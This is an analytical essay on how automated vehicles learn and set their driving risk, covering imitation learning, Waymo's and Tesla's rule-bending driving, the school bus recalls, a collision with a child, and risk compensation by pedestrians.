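Engineers who use imitation learning do not have to write the weights at all. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, describe its simplest form, behaviour cloning. The training data consist of N recorded moments, each pairing a situation s_i with what the driver did, a_i. Training adjusts the settings θ of a neural network to make this quantity as small as possible:

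L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π_θ(s_i), a_i)

Here π_θ(s_i) is the network's action in situation s_i, and ℓ measures how far that action is from the driver's. A network trained on enough data can learn skills that are hard to write as rules, such as edging forward to signal a turn.

The formula has no term for crashes. An hour of tailgating without incident produces thousands of training examples, and a network that copies them scores better than one that leaves more room. Behaviour cloning will also reproduce the thin margins that Summala and Näätänen attribute to habit. It copies the short gap but not the glance at a mirror or the knowledge of the road that may have made the gap tolerable for the driver.

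It can also produce behaviour that no driver showed. Suppose half the drivers in some situation accelerate at 2 m/s² to take a gap and the other half wait. If ℓ is the squared difference, a common choice, the network that scores best accelerates at 1 m/s² and creeps into the junction. Engineers avoid this by having the network choose among several distinct actions.

Small errors also compound. The recordings mostly show competent driving, so they contain few examples of recovering from a mistake. When the network drifts slightly towards the kerb, it enters a situation that was rare in its training data, does worse there, and drifts further. One remedy, called DAgger, is to let the network drive, ask an expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, and add the answers to the training data. Rahmani and colleagues note that this is expensive, and that recordings usually lack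 the rare, dangerous events that matter most for safety.

Inverse reinforcement learning is a kind of imitation that tries to infer what drivers want, expressed as a reward function, and then finds driving that achieves it. This works better in unfamiliar situations than copying drivers' actions directly. But it assumes that people already drive in roughly the best way to get what they want, so it will treat a habit of following too closely as a preference for doing so. Many different reward functions can also explain the same driving, and they may lead to different actions in an emergency.

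### How Waymo corrects what it copies

Developers can correct imitated risk by adding a penalty for it. Rahmani and colleagues describe BC-SAC, a Waymo method that starts with behaviour cloning and then uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. Waymo trained the software on more than 100,000 miles of real driving and found that the added reward made it significantly more reliable in difficult situations.

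Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that the company now relies less on human examples. Waymo used to depend heavily on recordings of manual driving, but it now has far more driverless miles than manually driven ones. A separate AI system, the Critic, searches the driverless miles for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains the driving software on them, and tests the result in simulation before release. The software also practises in simulation, with rewards and penalties.

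Training with rewards and penalties again involves a trade-off between risk and progress. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the Critic detects unsafe and unlawful driving and also assesses how smoothly the car gets through a turn. If training penalises a hesitant turn, someone has decided how much hesitation is acceptable for a given gain in safety.

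A separate system in Waymo's cars makes a final check of every planned path against physical limits and traffic law, and can block a path that risks a collision. Like RSS, it can stop a bad plan whatever the training data contained. A path that passes these checks can still frighten a cyclist. Neither of Waymo's posts gives the margins that the system enforces, so readers can't tell from the posts how much risk the company accepts.

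Waymo told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that competitors increasingly rely on a single "end-to-end" system, which takes in sensor data and produces driving, and that this adds risk because even the best models hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument is sound for risks learned by imitating human drivers. An independent check can catch risky behavior that a single network would otherwise carry out, although an end-to-end system could have such a check too.

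These corrections depend heavily on simulation. Waymo's simulated traffic reacts when its car brakes or swerves, which is much better than replaying recordings in which other road users can't respond. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues pointed out that a simulator accurate for one way of driving may be inaccurate for another. If new software occasionally confuses people by doing something odd, and the simulator doesn't model that confusion, the resulting crashes will appear only on the road. The problem is worst when a company changes its cars' risk tolerance, because the simulation is then based on recordings of how people reacted to the old driving.

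### The freezing robot

Software that assumes other people won't react to it can become too cautious to move. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes a robot in a crowd that stops once its surroundings become so complicated that its planner rates every way forward as unsafe.

Part of the cause is uncertainty about where people will walk. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s could be 4.2 metres away in three seconds. If the planner cannot predict the direction, it has to avoid a circle of about 55 square metres for that one person, and a few such circles cover a whole room. Better prediction would shrink them, but *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) recounts an argument that even perfect knowledge of each person's path would not solve the problem. In a dense crowd, the gaps may all be narrower than the robot. People get through because others shift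 slightly for them, and a planner that leaves this out will find no route.

A car waiting to join a packed motorway may never find a safe gap unless other drivers make room. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered a rule that a lane change must leave every other driver unaffected, but rejected it as over-cautious because cars obeying it would block traffic.

The remedy is to predict the robot's path and everyone else's together. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) starts by separately forecasting many possible paths for each person and for the robot. It then multiplies the probability of every combination of paths by a factor that falls when any two come close. One parameter in this factor sets the safety margin and another sets how strongly it applies. This favors combinations in which a person and the robot each step aside a little, and the robot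 follows its part of the most likely combination. At each step, the robot observes what people do and recalculates.

The team tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, sending a robot six metres through the crowd. They completed 488 of roughly 800 attempted runs in about three months. At densities near one person per square metre, their best cooperative planner did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A widely used type of planner that reacts only to its immediate surroundings failed above 0.55 people per square metre. The planner that expected people to cooperate was therefore both safer and less likely to get stuck. This is the best evidence here that assuming the worst about everyone is not always the safe choice.

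The experiment also shows that the method relies heavily on people noticing the robot. Diners barely noticed an early version, so the team enlarged it to the size of a human torso and gave it a head with a sun hat. An operator stayed within a few metres in every run, which the team acknowledge probably influenced the crowd. A slow robot has time to stop if someone doesn't step aside as predicted, but a car at 40 km/h may not, so it needs a separate check that it can still avoid a collision if the other person does nothing.

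For cars, these planners usually put a prediction of other drivers' responses into a cost function. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, find that developers rarely test such planners properly with people. Most tests use simulated drivers, whose behaviour often comes from simple models known to misrepresent humans. There is therefore very little evidence on which to predict that another driver will brake. The original study of one of the most influential planners had eight human participants, and one of the most thorough evaluations had 24, each of whom met the planner only three times.

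### Predicting who will give way

People differ in how readily they yield, and a planner can try to estimate this for each driver. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, borrow a measure from psychology called social value orientation, which describes how someone weighs their own reward against another person's. They write it as an angle φ (phi) and define a driver's utility as

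g = cos(φ) × (reward to self) + sin(φ) × (reward to other)

At φ = 0 the driver is egoistic and cares only about their own reward. At 45 degrees the driver is prosocial and counts both rewards equally, and at 90 degrees only the other person's reward counts. A negative angle makes the driver competitive, so they count another driver's loss as a gain. Suppose that pulling out now would save a driver 6 seconds and cost someone else 8. An egoistic driver would go, and a prosocial one would wait. At 20 degrees the driver would still go, because the weights are 0.94 for their own time and 0.34 for the other person's, and 0.94 × 6 is more than 0.34 × 8.

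The automated car watches another vehicle, predicts how it would move at various angles, which represent how egoistic or altruistic its driver is, and picks the angle that best matches the vehicle's actual movement. It then plans its own movements, assuming that every driver will choose their best response to the others. In a simulated left turn, two egoistic cars drove on, a third, altruistic car slowed down, and the automated car turned in front of it.

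The researchers tested the predictions on 92 real merges onto a busy American highway. Compared with a simple model in which drivers ignore each other, modelling drivers as egoists who respond to one another cut the error in predicted positions by 5%. Giving each driver the best fixed angle cut it by 18%, and updating the angle during the merge cut it by 25%. Merging drivers were more competitive than those already in the lane. One driver refused to open a gap, then dropped back a few seconds later, so a single label such as "selfish" would have been wrong for part of the encounter.

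These gains are useful, but a smaller average error does not mean that a car can safely pull out in front of someone. In the simulated merge, the estimate of φ was unreliable until the two cars began to affect each other strongly, so the car can tell whether a driver will yield only when it is already close. Movement is also an ambiguous sign of generosity, because someone who slows down while looking at a phone could score as prosocial even though pulling out in front of them would be especially dangerous.

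A designer must also choose an angle φ for the automated car itself. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a prosocial setting may be desirable, but that the car could become more competitive when merging. *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* (2023) found that, in moderate and heavy traffic, egoism kept vehicles moving better than altruism at the same level of courtesy but was less safe. Courteous vehicles could also benefit from their own courtesy, particularly in heavy traffic. The choice of φ affects who has to brake, but φ is not a risk tolerance, since a considerate driver can still misjudge a gap.

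### Always yielding, never yielding, or responding

Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, studied how people feel when an automated car responds to them. Fifty licensed drivers in New York City completed the study, and six others dropped out with motion sickness. Each participant used a virtual-reality headset, steering wheel and pedals to drive through junctions that had yield signs but no traffic lights. An automated car adjusted its speed to arrive at about the same time as the participant.

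The car behaved in one of three ways. The responsive version used a neural network, trained on earlier encounters between human drivers, to continually decide whether to cross. The "never yield" version drove straight through. The "always yield" version slowed down, held a low, steady speed until it reached the junction, and then drove through. Each participant met all three versions in four layouts, giving 600 encounters. The researchers analysed the 544 in which the participant had noticed the other car.

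People found the responsive car the most familiar, rating it 8.27 out of 10 on average, against 7.30 for the car that always yielded and 7.41 for the one that never yielded. They also found it less stressful than those two cars, by 0.49 and 0.78 points respectively, and more relaxing, by 0.55 and 0.90 points. People hesitated most with the car that always yielded, by about 0.4 points, and the other two did not differ significantly. The size of that effect depended on the layout and on who had right of way.

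In interviews, 20 participants called the never-yielding car aggressive and 15 called it reckless. But one said its firm decision to go made it easy to know what to do. With the always-yielding car, another said, "I didn't know if I was supposed to go or not." One participant recalled meeting Waymo cars in San Francisco, where both sides had "stopped and stared at each other for up to 30 seconds".

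The study supports responsive driving, but it is weaker evidence against yielding than it seems. The "always yield" car crept towards the junction instead of stopping to wait, and one participant compared it to pushy drivers who inch forward to hurry others along. A car that stopped early and clearly might have caused much less hesitation. Participants were also young, with a mean age of 27, and came from a city where nearly everyone the researchers asked found the aggressive car's driving familiar.

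The published results cover only what participants reported feeling. The researchers recorded how people steered and braked but left the analysis of those data for a separate paper, so the ratings cannot show whether the responsive car left larger safety margins or would have crashed less often. People could feel comfortable with a network trained on human encounters because it takes the risks that New Yorkers are used to.

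## Deciding when to follow human custom over traffic rules

An automated car that drives the way people do will sometimes break the law. How much that matters depends on the rule. A driver stuck behind a stopped delivery truck may have to cross a double yellow line to get past it. Drivers break other rules out of habit, such as by rolling through stop signs on quiet streets or keeping up with speeding traffic. Some rules protect people who can't protect themselves, such as children getting off a school bus or a pedestrian who has stepped into a crosswalk.

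Passing the truck is the easiest of these to defend. Chris Ludwick of Waymo told Bindley that road rules can conflict, since a driver who obeys the double line may be obstructing traffic. The car can also break the rule without accepting a thin safety margin. If it spends 6 seconds in the oncoming lane at 5 m/s, it covers 30 metres, while a vehicle approaching at 50 km/h covers 83 metres. The car therefore needs at least 113 metres of empty lane, plus whatever extra the designers want, and it can wait if it can't see that far.

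Speeding with traffic is harder to justify. Other drivers will close in on and overtake a car that keeps to the limit, which carries some risk. But the extra speed endangers pedestrians. Suppose a child steps out at a distance where a car braking from 30 mph would just stop in time. A car braking equally hard from 35 mph would hit the child at about 18 mph, or faster once reaction time is included.

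### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

Waymo's cars once yielded so often that they delayed people. In the WUKY radio interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, Bindley recalled that when a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo always let the other driver go first.

That was changing by mid-2025. SFist's *It's not your imagination* (2025), a June summary of San Francisco Chronicle reporting, describes a ride-along with William Riggs, an engineering professor who had been documenting the cars' behaviour. Riggs saw "a lot more anticipation and assertiveness". The cars had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road, as most human drivers do, although this is technically against the rules.

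Waymo confirmed the change. David Margines, a director of product management, said engineers made it because they wanted passengers to arrive sooner and because an assertive driver is more predictable, since other people expect that kind of driving. He also said Waymo's data showed that the new behaviour had made the cars safer. SFist had not seen the data. Waymo was updating other parts of its software over the same period, so even a real fall in crashes would not show that assertive driving caused it.

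Bindley's article in the Wall Street Journal that December brought the change to wide attention. Sophia Yen was driving behind two Waymos in a two-lane tunnel in September when they changed lanes at the same moment, which she had never seen anyone do there. Police in San Bruno pulled over a Waymo that made a U-turn in front of a no-U-turn sign, and an operator apologised to them through the car's speaker. Bindley describes another Waymo at a four-way stop that set off at the same time as the car beside it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. Some passengers were pleased. Jennifer Jeffries, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, used to avoid them for trips downtown but now takes them, though they sometimes alarm her by passing close to other cars.

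Only some of this behaviour was clearly intended. Waymo says it made its cars more assertive and taught them to cross a double line to get around a stopped truck. It also says it designs them to respect the rules of the road and to come to a full stop at stop signs. Bindley's article contains only one report of a rolling stop, and it is second-hand. Ludwick wouldn't discuss particular violations. The U-turn could have been a deliberate trade-off, but the car could equally have missed the sign.

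Some journalists have blamed the new driving style for much more. In *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, Wilkins blames it for an incident in which a Waymo drove past a red light into a police standoff, and he also mentions a dog and a cat that Waymos hit. He gives no evidence that more cautious software would have acted differently in any of these cases.

### Tesla's rolling stops and driving profiles

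Tesla deliberately programmed its cars to commit a common traffic violation, which is further than Waymo says it has gone. Tesla's Full Self-Driving system requires a person to watch the road and be ready to take over. From late 2020, test versions let cars roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph, but only on roads with limits of 30 mph or less and when the software detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction. After meetings with NHTSA, the federal regulator, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars in early 2022 and switched the feature off. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries.

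These conditions made Tesla's rolling stop more careful than many human drivers'. But they all depended on the software detecting whoever was there, and stop signs are partly meant to protect people drivers fail to notice. At 5.6 mph, a car covers 2.5 metres every second. Stopping takes a few seconds and gives the software another chance to detect a pedestrian, and the pedestrian another chance to see the car.

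Tesla later let drivers choose how aggressively the system behaves. Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* quotes the company's description of its fastest profile, Mad Max, as having "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than Hurry, the next one down. Magid's *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed* reports that Mad Max, one of five profiles, ignores speed limits and may reach 85 mph. It also reports that Tesla has removed the setting that let drivers cap the car's speed. A driver who wanted quick lane changes without speeding would have lost the simplest way to get both.

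NHTSA's response to Tesla's Mad Max mode was mild. According to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025), the agency asked Tesla for information and said that the person behind the wheel is fully responsible for obeying traffic law. Earlier in October 2025, it had opened a wider investigation of 2.9 million Teslas to review 58 reports of traffic violations with Full Self-Driving in use, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. That investigation covers red lights, signs and lane markings, and the agency did not open it because of Tesla's driving profiles.

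NHTSA's investigation of Tesla has moved slowly. The agency sent Tesla detailed questions in December 2025, and NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for some answers to 23 February after Tesla said it still had 8,313 records to check by hand. In March 2026 the agency stepped up an investigation of Full Self-Driving, but Electrek explains that this was a separate one about poor visibility.

More complaints about speed followed. *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that a Belgian road-safety group tested the system around Brussels and found that it broke the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October 2026 NHTSA was considering a petition alleging that Tesla's taxis speed in active school zones. The agency puts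 that fleet at about 1,000 vehicles. The petition is only an allegation, but speeding in a school zone is more serious than a rolling stop at an empty junction. Mad Max itself appears to have led to no stronger regulatory action than the request for information.

### Yielding at crosswalks

Waymo's cars were failing to yield to some pedestrians before anyone reported that the cars had become assertive. In December 2024, Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, described trying to cross his street in San Francisco at a marked crosswalk. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) recounts that Fowler would step onto the crosswalk, look at the approaching Waymo and wait to see whether it stopped. In one week he recorded more than a dozen that did not stop.

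Waymo told Fowler that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. Some prediction is unavoidable because people stand at kerbs for many reasons, but Fowler had already stepped into the road. The software can mistake someone who pauses there to check that a car is stopping for someone who has decided not to cross. Pedestrians who pause to check can therefore lose the priority they would have kept by recklessly walking on.

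One man ran this test at one crosswalk. He did not report how many Waymos stopped for him or how often human drivers did, so we can't tell whether Waymos were worse than other cars. The test does show that a fleet known for extreme politeness could still fail to give way to a pedestrian. A company can make its cars polite to other drivers without making them cautious around people on foot.

### Stopped school buses

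American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo on a side street in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then drove around the front of it, near children who were getting off, and past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation with the notice *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), in which it reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened already, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

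Waymo's cars had also been illegally passing school buses in Texas. By late November the Austin school district had documented 19 violations and had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked on behalf of NHTSA whether Waymo would agree. Waymo would not, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company thought its latest software had made the cars safe enough to continue.

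Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. This had caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and drive on, breaking a rule that protects children in order to follow one about obstruction. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

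It is reasonable to suspect a link to the assertive driving style, but nobody has confirmed one, and Waymo's explanation does not mention that style. The timing fits, because Waymo deployed the August release widely in mid-September, the same month as the tunnel and the U-turn. The reasoning also resembles Ludwick's defence of crossing a double line, since the car weighs obstruction against another rule. But a car can also cause this problem by being too considerate, and the feature that misfired was older than the August release.

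Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. One, on 12 January 2026 in Austin, resulted from a remote worker's error rather than assertive driving. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent the worker, who was in Michigan, a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

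Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo did. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, says in Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) that the company is confident its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. That may be true, and it would satisfy a standard based on the average driver, but not the British draft principles, which compare automated vehicles with drivers who obey the rules. A taxi driver who passed a school bus would not be excused because other drivers do it too, and the excuse is no better for a company that can correct its whole fleet with one update.

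The cases were still open in late 2026. NHTSA closed its first investigation and on 6 November opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether Waymo's fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was in place. The agency is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. A recall query can lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

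The NTSB is investigating separately. It has no enforcement power, but companies usually adopt its recommendations. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

### The Santa Monica collision

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes five cars queued at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one, went round the front of it and ran into the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo, coming the other way at 17 mph, braked but hit her. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

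The speed limit where the car hit her was 25 mph, so the car was well below it. Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car slowed to under 6 mph before contact, and that according to its model a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Like Waymo's tests against NIEON, this comparison starts both drivers at the same speed and measures who brakes better.

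NHTSA is investigating whether a Waymo car was appropriately cautious before it struck a child near a school, including whether it should have been going more slowly. The notice opening the investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), lists what was visible beforehand: other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles, during school drop-off.

The speed limit was 15 mph until about 40 feet before the point of the collision. If the car had kept to 15 mph after leaving that zone and braked just as hard from the same spot, then by a rough calculation it would have stopped before reaching her. On Waymo's figures, its braking was enough to stop a vehicle travelling at nearly 16 mph over the distance it braked before impact. This assumes steady braking and takes Waymo's rounded speeds at face value, but it suggests that slightly more caution would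 have achieved as much as the car's very fast reactions did.

No official account links the collision to the assertive style, and investigators have not so far identified a rule that the car broke. The NTSB had not determined a cause when it published its preliminary report in March 2026. That November, the Reuters report carried by Claims Journal mentioned NHTSA's investigation but gave no outcome.

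### Whether people should adapt to machines instead

Margines assumed that if automated cars and people drive differently, the cars should change. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids question this in *Automated cars meet human drivers* (2020). They agree that the difference is a problem, because automated cars and people form their expectations in different ways. Each can misjudge what the other will do, and some of those misjudgements will cause crashes. One solution is to make the cars drive more like people. But people speed and break other rules, and a habit that is wrong for a human driver is still wrong for a car that copies it to fit in.

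Nyholm and Smids therefore also consider making human driving more like automated driving. Speed limiters could stop people from speeding, and alcohol interlocks could stop a car from starting when its driver has been drinking. Such devices restrict drivers' freedom, but Nyholm and Smids argue that if automated driving becomes much safer, people who choose to keep driving may have a duty to take extra precautions. Their argument is convincing for speeding and drunk driving, where the freedom at stake is mostly a freedom to endanger others. It is less convincing for crossing a double yellow line to pass an obstruction, where the human habit is sensible and the rule is the problem. Lawmakers could write an exception for this case so that neither people nor machines would have to break the law.

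Following custom is safer only when the people nearby expect it, and they often expect different things. At a stop sign, the driver behind may expect a car to roll through, while a pedestrian about to cross expects it to stop. If the car stops and the driver behind misjudges it, the likely result is a low-speed bump between two cars. If it rolls through and the pedestrian misjudges it, the car may hit someone who has no protection. Predictability doesn't justify following custom around school buses, because children don't expect a stopped car to start again.

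The opposite worry is that automated vehicles that copy illegal habits will make those habits permanent. A person who rolls through stop signs affects the streets they use, but a company that teaches its software to do so spreads the habit to every car in its fleet overnight. The custom could also become harder to change, because other drivers would see thousands of cars breaking the rule with their makers' approval, and engineers would train later software on the resulting traffic.

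There is little evidence yet that people copy automated cars. In Austin, one driver followed the Waymo past the school bus, but four others had already passed the bus while the Waymo was correctly stopped, so they did not copy its good behaviour. The risk of entrenching bad habits is plausible enough to count against rolling stops, which save a few seconds, but it would be a weak reason to leave a line of cars stuck behind a van.

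### Who takes the risk and who gains

Suppose an automated car saves its passenger 2 seconds by moving off early at a crosswalk, but this adds a one-in-100-million chance of hitting a pedestrian. A planner that counts a collision as 20 million seconds of delay would count that risk as 0.2 seconds, less than the time saved, so the car would go. The calculation looks favourable because it adds everyone's gains and losses together, even though the passenger gets all of the time saved and the pedestrian takes on risk for no benefit.

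Ordinary driving also puts other people at risk without asking them. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Two drivers roughly meet this condition, because each endangers the other to a similar degree and both get to travel. A pedestrian poses almost no danger to the people in a car, so the exchange of risk between them is already unequal, and assertive driving makes it more so.

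A defender of assertive driving could reply that pedestrians do benefit, because they are safer if the cars replace human drivers who hit people more often, even if each car is a little pushier than it needs to be. Many pedestrians also take taxis. This is a good reason to allow the cars on the road, but it does little to justify the early start at the crosswalk, because pedestrians would be safer still if the same cars waited another 2 seconds.

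People disagree about whether automated vehicles should follow custom over traffic rules, and even one person can have mixed views. Cossette Drossler, a San Franciscan whom Bindley interviewed, doesn't want to sit behind a Waymo that makes a complete stop on an empty street, and admits to rolling through stop signs when it is safe. But she does not entirely trust the cars to judge when it is safe. Her views are more consistent than they may sound, because she can lose her licence for misjudging a stop, whereas California police could not ticket a driverless car at the time, though the law was about to change.

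Traffic law is the closest thing to consent from people outside the car, since they can vote for those who write it. A company that decides which rules its cars may break takes that decision away from them. This is a reason for companies to ask regulators for specific exceptions, and to publish them, rather than rely on what most drivers do without being penalized. An exception for passing a stopped truck on a clear road should be easy to get. One for school buses is hard to imagine. The usual argument about saving passengers' time would not have helped in Austin on 12 January, because the Waymo that passed the bus had no passengers.

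## Predicting how people will respond to a cautious vehicle

A company can decide how cautiously its cars drive, but it can't control how much of the safety gain is lost when other drivers cut in closer or pedestrians step out sooner. Researchers were debating this kind of response, mostly to seat belts, long before automated cars existed.

### How much of a safety gain people use up

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman studied the safety devices that American law had begun to require in cars. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been about 20% higher without them, but Peltzman could not find that benefit in the death figures. In Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he explains that belts encouraged more reckless driving because a crash was less likely to hurt the driver. Researchers call this kind of behavioural adaptation "risk compensation". Peltzman's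 figures also suggested that the devices had saved some people in cars but led to more pedestrian deaths.

Gerald Wilde went further in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), arguing that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk a population is willing to accept. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) describes a self-regulating loop, like a thermostat, in which people become more or less careful until the risk they run matches their target. On this theory, better brakes could not lower the accident rate for long unless people also came to want less risk. In *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, a debate between Wilde, Robertson and Pless, the case for the theory includes the example of countries that switched from driving on the left to the right. Drivers were more cautious at first and accidents fell, but only until people realised that the change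 was less dangerous than they had feared. This is decent evidence that people respond to the risk they perceive, but not that they return to exactly the same level of risk.

The long-run fall in the American road fatality rate is hard to reconcile with a fixed target level of risk. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) reports that the rate fell by an average of 3% a year from 1920 to 2010, which compounds to a fall of about 94%. A defender of Wilde could reply that Americans came to want less risk, but that explanation would fit any trend unless the target can be measured separately from the accident rate.

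Later studies mostly found that people offset only some of a safety gain, or none of it. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the engineering benefits were much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, reran Peltzman's model on richer data and found little or no offsetting.

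Seat-belt laws provide better evidence because American states adopted them at different times, so researchers can compare states with and without them. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found no significant support for compensation. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended that analysis to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with a 5 to 9% fall in deaths among people in vehicles. Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists showed no clear change, though they should have risen if belted drivers had become reckless. A few versions of the analysis did show a rise, so a small effect remains possible.

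Studies occasionally find that drivers offset a safety improvement completely. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examines Formula One between 1963 and 1973 and estimates that safety improvements left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. That is not very surprising, since a racing driver's job is to use any added safety to go faster. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) found a more worrying case for ordinary roads, where riskier driving appeared to cancel the benefit of early airbags and antilock brakes.

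Maheshri and Winston think that most road-safety research would miss compensation even if it were common. Researchers who rely on police reports see only the trips that ended in a crash, so they can't tell whether people with airbags drove faster and crashed more often. The objection is serious, but it applies less to the seat-belt studies, which compare death rates across whole states. Maheshri and Winston accept that such comparisons can work.

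If a cautious car would prevent 20 of every 100 crashes with everyone else driving as before, and changes in people's behavior cancelled 30% of that gain, it would still prevent 14. But seat belts may be a poor guide to that percentage. Most drivers never experience the benefit of their belt, but people save a few seconds each time a car gives way to them, and they can quickly learn to take advantage of it. The person taking advantage is also outside the car, so the problem involves two road users competing with each other.

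### The crossing game

Adam Millard-Ball analysed that contest for pedestrians in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). It resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. "Pedestrians routinely play the game of chicken," he writes, as quoted by UC Santa Cruz, then his university.

A pedestrian who wants to cross does best to wait if the driver is going to carry on, and the driver does best to stop if the pedestrian is already in the road. Either outcome is stable once both people expect it. On most streets the pedestrian, who has much more to lose, waits.

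If a car always stops, the pedestrian always goes first, as in Read and Thompson's game. Millard-Ball expects this to help cities build neighbourhoods around walking, but also to discourage people from using automated cars, because the cars would be slow in town. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), he imagines Manhattan, San Francisco and even downtown Phoenix gridlocked in 2050.

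To see how the change might happen, suppose a pedestrian gains 10 units by crossing now instead of waiting and loses 10,000 if hit. Suppose also that human drivers fail to stop 0.2% of the time and automated cars always stop. On a street with only human drivers, stepping out has an expected loss of 0.002 × 10,000 = 20 units, which is more than the 10 gained, so the pedestrian waits.

Now suppose that a share s of the cars are automated and nobody can tell which. The expected loss from stepping out falls to 20 × (1 − s), and stepping out becomes the better choice once s exceeds one half.

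| Automated share | Expected cost of stepping out | Pedestrian's best choice | Collisions per 100,000 chances to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | Wait | 0 |
| 25% | 15 | Wait | 0 |
| 60% | 8 | Step out | 80 |
| 75% | 5 | Step out | 50 |
| 100% | 0 | Step out | 0 |

When cautious vehicles reach 60% of traffic, pedestrians are right by their own reckoning to step out, but collisions go up because some of them step out in front of a human driver who fails to stop. In general, pedestrians start stepping out when the share of cautious vehicles reaches s = 1 − b/(qC), where b is the value of crossing now, q is the chance that a human driver fails to stop and C is the cost of being hit. Someone in a hurry, for whom crossing now is worth 15 units, starts at 25%. Since people value crossing now differently, and few have any idea what q is, the change on a real street would be gradual.

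If automated cars are labelled, pedestrians benefit from stepping out in front of them as soon as the first one is on the road. The delays therefore begin sooner, but labels avoid the collisions in the table because pedestrians still wait for human drivers. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) similarly concludes that pedestrians hesitate if they assume a person is driving and cross more boldly if they assume a computer is.

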